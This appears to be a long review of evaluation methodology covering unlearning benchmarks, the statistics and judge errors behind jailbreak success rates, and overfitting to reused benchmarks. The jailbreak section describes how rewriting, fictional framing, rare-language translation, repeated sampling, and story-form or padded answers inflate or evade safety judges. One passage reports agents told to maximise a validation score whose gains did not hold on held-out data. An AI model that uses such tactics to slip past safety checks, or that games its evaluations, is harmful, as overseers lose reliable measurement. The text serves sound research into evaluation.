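In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced GEMMU, an unlearning benchmark for models that take both images and text. They ran KL minimisation and RMU with identical settings on one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. They scored each method by the model's average performance on new examples of retained concepts minus its average performance on new examples of forgotten ones.

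RMU clearly won at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where KL minimisation appeared to do nothing, but KL minimisation won by a wide margin at 5 × 10⁻⁵. A team that ran only one of these comparisons would have had a clear result to publish, and more seeds would probably have confirmed it.

Giving every method the same learning rate doesn't treat them equally, because the effect of a learning rate depends on the loss it is used with. RMU has to disturb the numbers in one layer, whereas KL minimisation has to change the model's final answers, so there is little reason to expect both to need steps of the same size. When Chew and colleagues searched separately for each method on LLaVA, the best learning rates ran from 10⁻⁶ for plain gradient ascent, which only raises the forget loss, to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for IDK, a factor of 200. On the benchmark's fruit questions, IDK had almost no effect on the second model,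 Qwen3-VL-8B, at three of the four learning rates they tried, even after eight passes through the data. A shared weight decay caused the same problem for Lion and AdamW.

Five of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks in the comparison used the same settings for every method. Two tuned each method separately, and one didn't list its settings.

### The ranking after separate tuning

GEMMU covers 139 concepts, including real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, with five training images and ten test images for each. Questions either show a picture or name the concept in text. Both kinds come in multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and free-answer formats, which gives six scores each for the forget set and the retain set.

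Chew and colleagues tested nine methods on both models. They tried four learning rates for each method except MANU, which deletes neurons instead of training. For MANU, they tried four pruning ratios. They also tried three values of one extra setting for NPO, SCRUB and RMU. They chose the settings and the stopping point using the training examples, and used the test examples only for the final scores. The table shows the average of their six test scores for each set. Ranks are out of nine.

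| Method | LLaVA: forget | LLaVA: retain | Difference (rank) | Qwen: forget | Qwen: retain | Difference (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6 | 56.8 | −3.8 | 73.0 | 71.5 | −1.5 |
| Gradient difference | 1.7 | 62.6 | 60.9 (1) | 7.6 | 61.2 | 53.6 (2) |
| SCRUB | 36.6 | 67.8 | 31.1 (4) | 16.4 | 75.4 | 59.0 (1) |
| IDK | 36.6 | 71.0 | 34.4 (2) | 35.8 | 67.2 | 31.4 (3) |
| KL minimisation | 23.6 | 57.6 | 34.0 (3) | 70.9 | 71.5 | 0.6 (7) |
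| RMU | 33.3 | 51.2 | 17.9 (5) | 38.0 | 69.4 | 31.3 (4) |
| NPO | 44.1 | 44.0 | −0.1 (9) | 35.7 | 34.5 | −1.2 (9) |

Gradient difference, one of the oldest and simplest methods, ranked first on LLaVA and second on Qwen. MANU, a 2025 method that had beaten it on an earlier benchmark, ranked sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen.

The top places look reliable, since gradient difference leads by 26 points on LLaVA. The middle places don't look reliable, because every run used the same seed and IDK, in third place on Qwen, leads RMU in fourth by less than 0.1 points.

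KL minimisation's seventh place on Qwen may be another tuning error. The method barely changed the model, just as on LLaVA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The search chose 5 × 10⁻⁵ on LLaVA, but on Qwen it tried nothing above 2 × 10⁻⁵ and chose that value, so the effect of a higher rate is unknown. Other results may have the same problem. Eight of the nine methods have a learning rate, and in 11 of the 16 method-model pairs, the search chose the highest value it tried.

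### Comparing methods at matched retention

Subtracting one average from another also hides what each method did. RMU and IDK score almost the same on Qwen, but RMU removed only the link between a picture of a concept and what the model knows about that concept. After RMU, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about forgotten concepts fell from 88.8% to 2.5% when the question included a picture, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% when it gave the concept's name instead.

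The score is an average, so it can also hide damage. Gradient difference trains on the retain set, which raised LLaVA's accuracy on text-only fill-in-the-blank questions about retained concepts from 65.8% to 87.5%. But LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures fell from 72.3% to 48.5%. The average still rose because the gains from training outweighed this loss.

Each method really has a curve of possible results, running from gentle settings that remove little to harsh ones that damage a lot. Take two invented methods, applied to a model that starts with 80% accuracy on both sets:

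| Accuracy on retain set | Method A: accuracy on forget set | Method B: accuracy on forget set |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 50% | 38% |
| 72% | 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 8% | 20% |

If each method uses the setting with the largest difference between the two accuracies, the difference is 52 points for A and 44 for B. But at that setting, A reduces the model's retained accuracy by a quarter. B is the better choice for a developer who needs at least 76% retained accuracy, because at that level it leaves 12 points less of the unwanted knowledge than A does.

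To compare methods at matched retention, researchers first fix how much retained performance a model must keep, then measure how much each method removes. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) does this without retraining. It blends the weights from before and after unlearning,

(1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

and adjusts α until performance on the retained data is close to the original. The blended models then differ mainly in how much they have forgotten. *GRU* (2025) uses the same blending to compare methods at 85%, 90% and 95% retention, which shows whether the ranking depends on the level. A minimum standard is looser. *CALIBURN* (2026) accepts any drop in general ability up to 15%, so one method can still gain an advantage by spending more of that allowance than another.

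The published GEMMU scores allow a rough version of this comparison. If a method must keep at least 90% of the original accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures, gradient difference fails on both models, keeping about two thirds. Among the methods that pass, RMU has the lowest accuracy on forgotten concepts on both models, though it ranked fifth and fourth overall. This comparison uses only one of the six scores, from the type of question that suits RMU best. It also uses only the settings that did best on the original score, and gradient difference might pass with a lower learning rate.

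### Scores on the examples used for unlearning

A model can learn to fail on particular photographs of the Tokyo Tower and still recognise the tower in a new one. If researchers test it on the photographs they used for unlearning, they will think it has forgotten the tower. Conversely, the model may do well only on the retain-set examples it was just trained on, so testing it on those can make it seem to have retained more than it has.

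In an example that Chew and colleagues plot, testing the method on its training examples made it look better at both forgetting and retaining. Accuracy on the forget set was lower on those examples than on new ones, and accuracy on the retain set was higher. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks tested methods on the same data used for unlearning, and the other three separated the data only partly. Some also tested general ability on outside benchmarks, but that doesn't show whether the model has forgotten the target.

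The gap was much larger for questions with pictures than for text-only questions. Chew's team accept that testing on the training examples may be enough when the target is an exact string, such as a password or a credit card number.

Many benchmarks make unlearning easier by teaching a model invented facts and then trying to remove them. In GEMMU's tests with NPO, the model lost most of the invented facts in the first pass through the data, but lost knowledge of real faces and landmarks much more slowly under identical settings. A learning rate tuned on invented people may therefore be too low to remove knowledge of real ones.

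Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. A developer can remove recently added facts at no cost by going back to the earlier weights. For older knowledge, let γ be the drop in score that counts as forgetting, and let K be the most the score can change per unit of movement in the weights. The weights must then move by at least γ/K. If that movement harms other knowledge at least in proportion to its square, the cost to retained performance is at least

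μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where μ measures how steeply the harm grows and ε₀ limits how fast retained performance could improve at first. The bound is positive if ε₀ is small enough. They acknowledge that the assumption about squared harm is strong, so this proves a trade-off only for models that satisfy it.

### Text-only models: agreement on RMU, disagreement on gradient difference

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) gave each of eight text-only methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model must forget some of the 200 fictional authors it learned about through fine-tuning. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the forgetting, privacy and utility scores, so one very low score pulls the whole score down. The forgetting score rises as the model remembers less. The privacy score is highest when an attacker trying to identify the training data gets the same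 results as with a model that never saw the forget set. Utility measures general usefulness. The last column below is the harmonic mean without privacy.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
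| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

RMU beats NPO here, as it does in GEMMU. But gradient difference comes last of the eight because of the privacy score. Without that score, gradient difference would come first, and SimNPO would fall from first to sixth.

Leaving privacy out would be a mistake, though, because the model that never saw the forget set would then score worse than most of the unlearned ones. Gradient difference forgets too much, so its answers about the forgotten authors differ from those of a model that doesn't know them. A model that knew nothing would get about 25% on four-option questions by guessing. On LLaVA, gradient difference got 4.3% with pictures and 0% without, and GEMMU's score counts this as better forgetting instead of penalizing it.

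The tuning may have made the problem worse. Dorna and colleagues chose settings based only on forgetting and utility, since measuring privacy requires a retrained model that a real developer wouldn't have. That search would favour harsh settings for gradient difference, which then lower its final score. They report that the selection rule can change the ranking significantly.

NPO's results may also differ because the tests used different versions of the method. NPO preserved almost all of the model's utility in Dorna's test, but in GEMMU it damaged the knowledge it was meant to keep about as much as the knowledge it was meant to remove. GEMMU's description of NPO includes no term for the retain set. Dorna and colleagues had already noticed that two earlier benchmarks used different formulations of NPO.

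*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on TOFU again, with Llama-3.1-8B. After RMU, the model stopped giving the true answer to 86% of questions about the forgotten authors and still answered 99% of questions about other authors acceptably. For NPO, the figures were 75% and 83%. But after NPO, 38% of the model's answers about forgotten authors matched those of a model that had never seen those authors, compared with 12% after RMU. After RMU, the model often refuses to answer, and a refusal can itself reveal that information has been removed.

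Gradient difference made the model forget too little in this test, scoring only 49% on the first measure. All ten settings tried for it used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁵. The studies used different measures and searches, so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation, but this result is only weak evidence against the method.

A model that gives no correct answers may still hold the knowledge, as happened with the first TAR release. Dorna and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the forget set and compared their progress with that of a model that had never seen it. A score of 1 meant the unlearned models recovered no faster. A common measure of word overlap with the correct answer scored 0.48, and extraction strength, the most reliable of their 12 measures overall, scored 0.68. Many of the models had therefore kept something that made relearning quicker. The experiment evaluated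 the measures rather than the methods, so it doesn't show which method removes knowledge most permanently.

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, found something similar in image classifiers that had unlearned 100 classes. The unlearned models' accuracy looked increasingly like that of a model trained without those classes. But their internal representations were all still closer to the original model's, and the methods ranked in a different order when compared by representations instead of accuracy.

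### Tuning in recent papers

Settings borrowed from another paper can badly weaken a method, so Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, tuned each method on validation data separately for each network size and purpose. A setting that is ideal for one purpose can be wrong for the other because the goals differ. For privacy, they wanted the loss on forgotten examples to match the loss on unseen ones. To remove a bias, they wanted as many errors as possible on the forgotten examples.

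Rezaei and colleagues tuned on 15% of their evaluation data and reported results on the other 85%. The test questions still concern the same authors used for unlearning, but that is reasonable when the aim is to erase particular documents. The tuning budgets were less even, since on a benchmark of books they tried 12 combinations of settings for their own method and one combination, with a choice of five stopping points, for each rival.

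Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) published the search grids for their tests on image classifiers in *Learning with Unlearning*. Two rival methods had 12 and 36 candidate settings, and their own method had 32 for deleting a whole class. They chose settings on validation data, required each model to stay nearly as useful as a retrained one, and used the test set only after choosing.

They also repeated the search with three seeds, and the chosen settings varied a lot. For one rival method, SSD, the best value of a main hyperparameter was 100, 50 and 1 across the three seeds, on the same task and network. Either many values work about equally well or the validation scores are too noisy to find the best one. A single search couldn't have revealed either problem.

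The best settings also change with the data. *UnAct* (2026) reports the full grid for every method it compares. In its results, the best value of one SSD hyperparameter was 8 on one dataset, 15 on another and 50 on a third. The paper states that its settings were not chosen on held-out data.

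## Comparing jailbreak attacks and defences on small prompt sets

Researchers usually compare jailbreaks, and defences against them, by attack success rate. The count of harmful answers behind it comes at the end of several steps, and each one adds some error:

- Researchers choose a list of harmful requests, usually from a public benchmark. A different list would give a different score.
- An attack rewrites each request or adds text to it. Many attacks search at random for wording that works, so two runs can produce different prompts.
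- The target model answers, and random sampling can turn a refusal into compliance.
- A judge, usually another language model, labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and some of its labels are wrong.
- Researchers turn the labels into one result per request. Some count a single answer, while others count a request as a success if any of several hundred answers was harmful.

Even the list of requests can be faulty. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had used as violations of OpenAI's rules. Answering would clearly have broken the rules for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high success rate on this list is weak evidence about safety.

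### How many prompts a five-point difference needs

Commonly used sets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and Beyer and colleagues found papers that had cut them to 40, 50, 100 or 159. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, as in the earlier example with 4.1 points of noise, its success rate has a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. This interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were included.

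Comparing two variants is harder because both scores contain errors. Suppose their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, and researchers test them on separate sets of prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For rates of 50% and 45%, this is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 prompts per variant. A set of 500 has about a third of that.

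Testing both variants on the same prompts lowers the number of prompts needed. A prompt that breaks both variants, or neither, gives no information about which is safer. If exactly one variant breaks on a share d of the prompts, the expression in square brackets becomes d − (p₁ − p₂)².

| Prompts on which the variants differ | Prompts needed to detect 5 points | Difference detectable with 150 prompts |
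|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated results) | 1,560 | 16 points |
| 25% | 780 | 11 points |
| 20% | 620 | 10 points |
| 10% | 310 | 7 points |

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, uses a slightly simpler version of this formula. It stresses that the detectable difference depends on which two variants are compared as well as on the number of questions.

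The second row is a reasonable guess for two different models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models on tests such as mathematics and programming, and found that pairing roughly halved the variance of the difference. Two variants of one defence may agree more often than two different models do, although training them with different seeds would reduce their agreement.

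In the invented jailbreak defence, removing the filter raised harmful answers from 24 to 29 out of 200. In a paired test, the best case for the filter is that the variants differ only on those five prompts. Five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16, so even then the p-value is 0.06, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Removing the jailbreak prompts from training added ten harmful answers. The p-value is 0.002 if the variants differ only on those ten prompts, but 0.20 if they differ on 50, 30 in one direction and 20 in the other. The printed totals fit both cases, so readers need the result for each prompt.

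Researchers can also collect several answers to each prompt and average their scores. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), going from one answer per question to ten on a 198-question test lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

Sampling more answers per prompt doesn't replace using more prompts, though. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, used 1,000 prompts with five seeds each and reported 95% intervals, which is much better than usual. But its formula treats the 5,000 results as independent, which Miller warns against. At a success rate of 50%, that gives a margin of ±1.4 points, whereas the margin would be ±3.1 points if the five results for each prompt always agreed.

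Near-duplicate prompts cause the same problem. One set that Beyer and colleagues list has 1,920 prompts, but many are the same sentence with a different ending.

### Setup details and the number of attempts

Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 prompts and varied details that papers often leave out: the template that wraps the user's message, the filter that limits which tokens the attack can use, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Across five reasonable setups, the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

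Some of that range is probably luck. Each score has a standard deviation of about four points, so five identical setups with independent errors would typically span about ten points. Because the setups share prompts, luck should account for less than that. A simple mistake can make a larger difference. On Llama 2, mishandling one invisible space token cut the same attack's success rate from 91% to 63%. Anyone who copies a baseline's score from another paper risks a gap of this kind.

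A jailbreak's reported success rate can depend more on the number of attempts than on the attack itself. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that reported 89% success for its new method and 31% for an established rival. The new method got 392 answers to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while the rival got only one answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

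They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B with no attack at all, sampling 50 answers to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge found at least one harmful answer. In an earlier study with about 50 attempts per request, the best of 17 attacks scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, and the 160 requests include the doubtful political ones. Still, unless an attack clearly scores higher than repeated sampling alone, its score isn't evidence that its technique has any effect.

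Giving attacks unequal numbers of attempts can reverse their ranking, as unequal tuning did for optimizers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a fictional scene. On the model Vicuna, the rewriting attack led by 32 points when it had up to 25 attempts and the other had one, but trailed by 50 points when both had at most five. The second test also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) add that papers on new attacks often test older ones at a single setting.

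### Judges that make different mistakes on different variants

More prompts don't help if the judge is wrong in a consistent way. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. For one answer per prompt, the expected score is

measured rate = s · (true rate) + f · (1 − true rate)

A comparison of two systems can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes for the first system, but 90% and 30% for the second.

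Real judges can differ by far more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the answers. It ranked first of eight attacks by the first method and last by the second. They read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

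Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5.3 million answers. The attack success rates the judges gave differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Because the gap varied with the attack and the model, the choice of judge can change how they rank.

They also rechecked a published comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. The automated judge rated about 88% of o1's responses and about 79% of Claude's as safe, a significant difference (p = 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.38). The judge had underestimated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by 4.5. Beyer and colleagues think the original paper's wider conclusions still hold, because OpenAI also ran larger internal tests.

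*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) reports the largest human check of automated judges, with 6,642 human labels for answers that four models gave to four attacks and to plain requests. One automated judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, but only 1,437 of the human labels (22%) agreed. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance.

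These figures make judges look worse than they would on ordinary answers, because the selection left out plain refusals, which are easy to label. But attack success rates count flagged answers, so errors among those answers matter a great deal. Errors also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of recording at least one false success across 50 harmless answers to the same request.

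Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate, which tries many altered copies of a request, fell to the lowest. The correction is rough because it ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, which nobody labelled. It can also make the rate too low for an attack with many flagged answers to the same request, since only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed.

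Even the wording of the judge's instructions can change the measured rate of harmful answers. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge 12 versions of the same instructions, and the rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Copyright requests seem to have caused most of this variation, since their rate moved by 39.6 points and no other category's moved by more than 5.4. The safest and least safe of the six models kept their ranks under nearly every version, but those in the middle often swapped.

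### A change of style that looks like safety

A component of a defence can change a model's writing style without making its answers less harmful. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how such style changes affect judges' verdicts. They had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles, including as stories. New human labels matched the old ones almost perfectly, so the rewriting hadn't made the answers safer. But the HarmBench judge, one of the most widely used, missed 36% of the harmful answers in story form, up from 12%.

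The published error rates show how many of the 100 answers each judge flagged:

| Judge | Flagged in the original style | Flagged as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 55 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 30 | 17 |
| WildGuard | 55 | 47 |
| Llama Guard | 54 | 58 |

Suppose the extra loss term in the invented defence did nothing except make the model answer in stories. In an ablation table, the term could appear to reduce harmful answers by 16 points if the HarmBench judge scored them, but would appear to make the defence slightly worse if Llama Guard did. Running new seeds and more prompts would reproduce the same false result, as it would for the image defences that only blocked the attacker's gradient. The test included only 50 harmful answers, so the exact size of each shift is uncertain, but the number the HarmBench judge missed rose from 6 to 18, which is too large an increase to put down to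 chance.

Length can have a similar effect. When Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless passage to each answer, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful answers. Judges can also wrongly flag harmless answers. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a judge did this more often on models with a defence called circuit breakers, which would hide part of any real gain from the defence.

As with TAR, a lower score may also mean that the model is less capable. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 20 attacks on 11 models and found that an attack can fail because the model can't carry out the disguised request, rather than because it refuses.

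If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can reverse the formula for the measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For the HarmBench judge in the original style, this gives (55 − 22) / (88 − 22), or 50%, which is correct. In story form, s falls to 64% and f to 14%, and the formula gives (39 − 14) / (64 − 14), again 50%. But if the researchers measure the error rates only in the original style and apply them to both variants, the corrected rate for the stories is 26%, and the false gain grows from 16 points to 24. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this use of one shared correction.

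Researchers therefore have to estimate the error rates from human labels on each variant's own answers. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. If about half of those were harmful, the check would probably reveal a 24-point shift in the share of harmful answers missed, but not a five-point shift.

### The case for small, quick tests

Beyer and colleagues also give the case against their own proposals, much of which concerns the computing required. With its usual settings, one common attack runs the target model 256,000 times for each prompt. Testing one variant on 1,560 prompts would take about 400 million runs, which few university groups could afford. Small sets let researchers try an idea quickly, and 50 prompts are enough to show that an attack almost always works. A well-chosen sample can also give results close to those from a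 much larger set. On a knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions, 100 selected questions closely reproduced models' scores.

They argue similarly that no rule for judging answers will settle every case, because language is ambiguous, and that automated judges are the only practical way to label millions of answers. Image generation improved rapidly even though researchers had long criticised its standard measures.

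This is a good argument when effects are large. But if two conditions are tested on the same 50 prompts and their results differ on 20% of them, the smallest detectable difference is about 17 points, and most gaps in an ablation table are smaller. Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of experiments in language processing, gives an example in which the true gain is two points. With 500 test examples, researchers would detect the gain only about 25% of the time, and statistically significant results would overstate it by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 examples, they would detect it nearly 80% of the time, and the average overstatement would fall to a factor of 1.1.

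Quick tests on 50 prompts are therefore best used to find leads. Some of the remedies need very little computing. Researchers can publish the result for each prompt, which lets readers run a paired test, and they can check 100 answers per variant by hand without running the attack again.

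## Reused benchmarks: when gains carry over to fresh data and when they do not

Many jailbreak researchers test on the same few hundred public prompts and adjust their methods after seeing the scores. Even if nobody trains on those prompts, they influence which version of a method researchers keep. For example, one setting of a defence might, by chance, refuse three oddly worded requests in the benchmark. Its score improves, and the team builds the next version on that setting. *The reusable holdout* (Google Research, 2015) explains that the usual guarantee for held-out data fails once a team changes its model in response to an earlier score.

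### How far scores can drift from the truth

Start with the easier case, in which researchers fix k variants before seeing any scores and test them all on n randomly drawn examples. For one variant, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured rate is off by ε or more to 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of the k variants is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting that total to 5% and solving for ε gives

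ε = √( ln(40k) / (2n) )

so the error is of order √(log k / n). The table shows this limit in percentage points.

| Variants tested | 200 examples | 10,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Typical errors are smaller than the limit, because the limit has to cover every variant at once. Going from one variant to a million only about doubles the limit, while cutting the test set from 10,000 examples to 200 makes it seven times as large.

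The logarithm disappears when researchers use earlier scores to choose later variants. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, gives a simple example. If 200 programs answer 200 yes-or-no questions at random, the best will score about 60% by luck. If every program that scored above 50% then votes on each question, the group scores roughly 70%, because each has a slight lucky advantage on these particular questions and voting combines the advantages. On new questions, the group is still right only half the time. In general, with k programs and n questions, this method creates a false gain of order √(k/n).

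The limit is higher for adaptive choices because it has to cover every variant the researchers could have reached. A test with n examples has n + 1 possible scores, and each score could lead researchers to try a different next variant. After k rounds, they could have reached any of about (n + 1)^k variants. Using that number in the formula replaces ln k with k · ln(n + 1). For 40 rounds on 200 prompts, the limit rises from 13.6 points to 73, so it guarantees almost nothing.

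### New test sets for old image benchmarks

If researchers came close to this worst case, popular benchmarks would soon become useless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger image benchmark with 1,000 classes. Both benchmarks had been in heavy use for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and tested a wide range of published models. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models.

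| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

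Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drop: sampling error, overfitting to the old test, and a difference between the old and new images. Sampling error could explain only about one point. If overfitting were the main cause, the newest models should have dropped the most, because they followed the most tuning on the old test, but they dropped the least. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images.

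The figure of 1.7 may overstate how robust newer models are, because a model at 98% accuracy makes few errors to begin with. Converting each accuracy to a position on a bell curve largely removes this effect. All seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's summary then drop by nearly the same amount, 0.42 to 0.47 standard deviations. This is consistent with the new images being harder and gives no sign that newer models had overfitted more.

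The ranking was less stable among models with similar scores. On the original ImageNet test, PNASNet came first and a related model, NASNet-A Large, came fourth, 0.4 points behind. On the new test, NASNet-A Large came first and PNASNet third. The study is therefore good evidence for trusting large gaps on a reused benchmark, but not small ones.

### Kaggle contests and their outliers

A rebuilt test set always differs a little from the original, which makes overfitting hard to isolate. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, usually avoids this problem by splitting each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the winner.

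In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 contests and found little overfitting. They looked most closely at the four largest contests scored by accuracy, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions. Even among the top 10% of submissions in those four, the two scores differed by only about one point.

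Five of the 34 accuracy contests had larger gaps. One did not split its data randomly. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues treated all five as outliers and suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

Jailbreak benchmarks, with their few hundred prompts, look more like the outliers than the other contests. This doesn't mean that researchers have overfitted them. Small tests give noisy scores even without overfitting, and in the outlier contests the gap shrank among the very best submissions, whereas overfitting should widen it. But the reassuring result came mostly from large tests. Kaggle contestants also know that hidden data will decide the prize, which gives them a reason to avoid overfitting that researchers using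 a public benchmark don't have.

### Why reuse does less harm than it could

Hardt, who worked on the Kaggle study, has since written a book on why benchmarks work, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Princeton University Press, 2026). In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes of benchmarks: "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." He argues that benchmarks are scientifically useful mainly for ranking models, since scores rarely carry over even to similar data. In one test of this idea, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

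One explanation for the lack of overfitting is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best. They ignore the exact scores of failed variants, so those scores can't affect later choices, and the number of variants researchers could have reached is far below (n + 1)^k. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Hardt built this behaviour into a leaderboard called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. The bound on its error again grows only with the logarithm of k, even when contestants adapt to what they see.

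Published models also tend to make the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, on average. The figure would have been 62% if their mistakes were independent. Because similar models' scores tend to be too high or too low together, picking the best one produces a smaller false gain. By a more exact calculation than the formula above, 50,000 images can measure about 257,000 fixed models to within one point, and allowing for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

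A third explanation is that successful methods are easy to describe. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents improve models on eight tasks by watching a validation score. A second agent summarised each winning strategy in as few as 32 tokens, and a third rebuilt the model from the summary without access to the validation data. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals. The number of possible 32-token summaries is limited, so each can carry little information about particular test examples. One task, close to safety work, was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, using a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

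However, when the researchers gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These false gains disappeared when another agent rebuilt the models from short summaries.

Ordinary tuning usually causes much less inflation. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* trained 36,000 models, covering eight designs on each of five benchmarks, and tried 30 random settings per run. Choosing settings on the test set instead of a validation set raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on RTE, a language task with fewer than 2,800 examples in total. A design overtook a rival in only 2 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark when every design was tuned on the test set, but in 18 when only that design was. Unequal tuning also did the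 most harm in comparisons of optimizers.

### Mathematics tests with 30 questions

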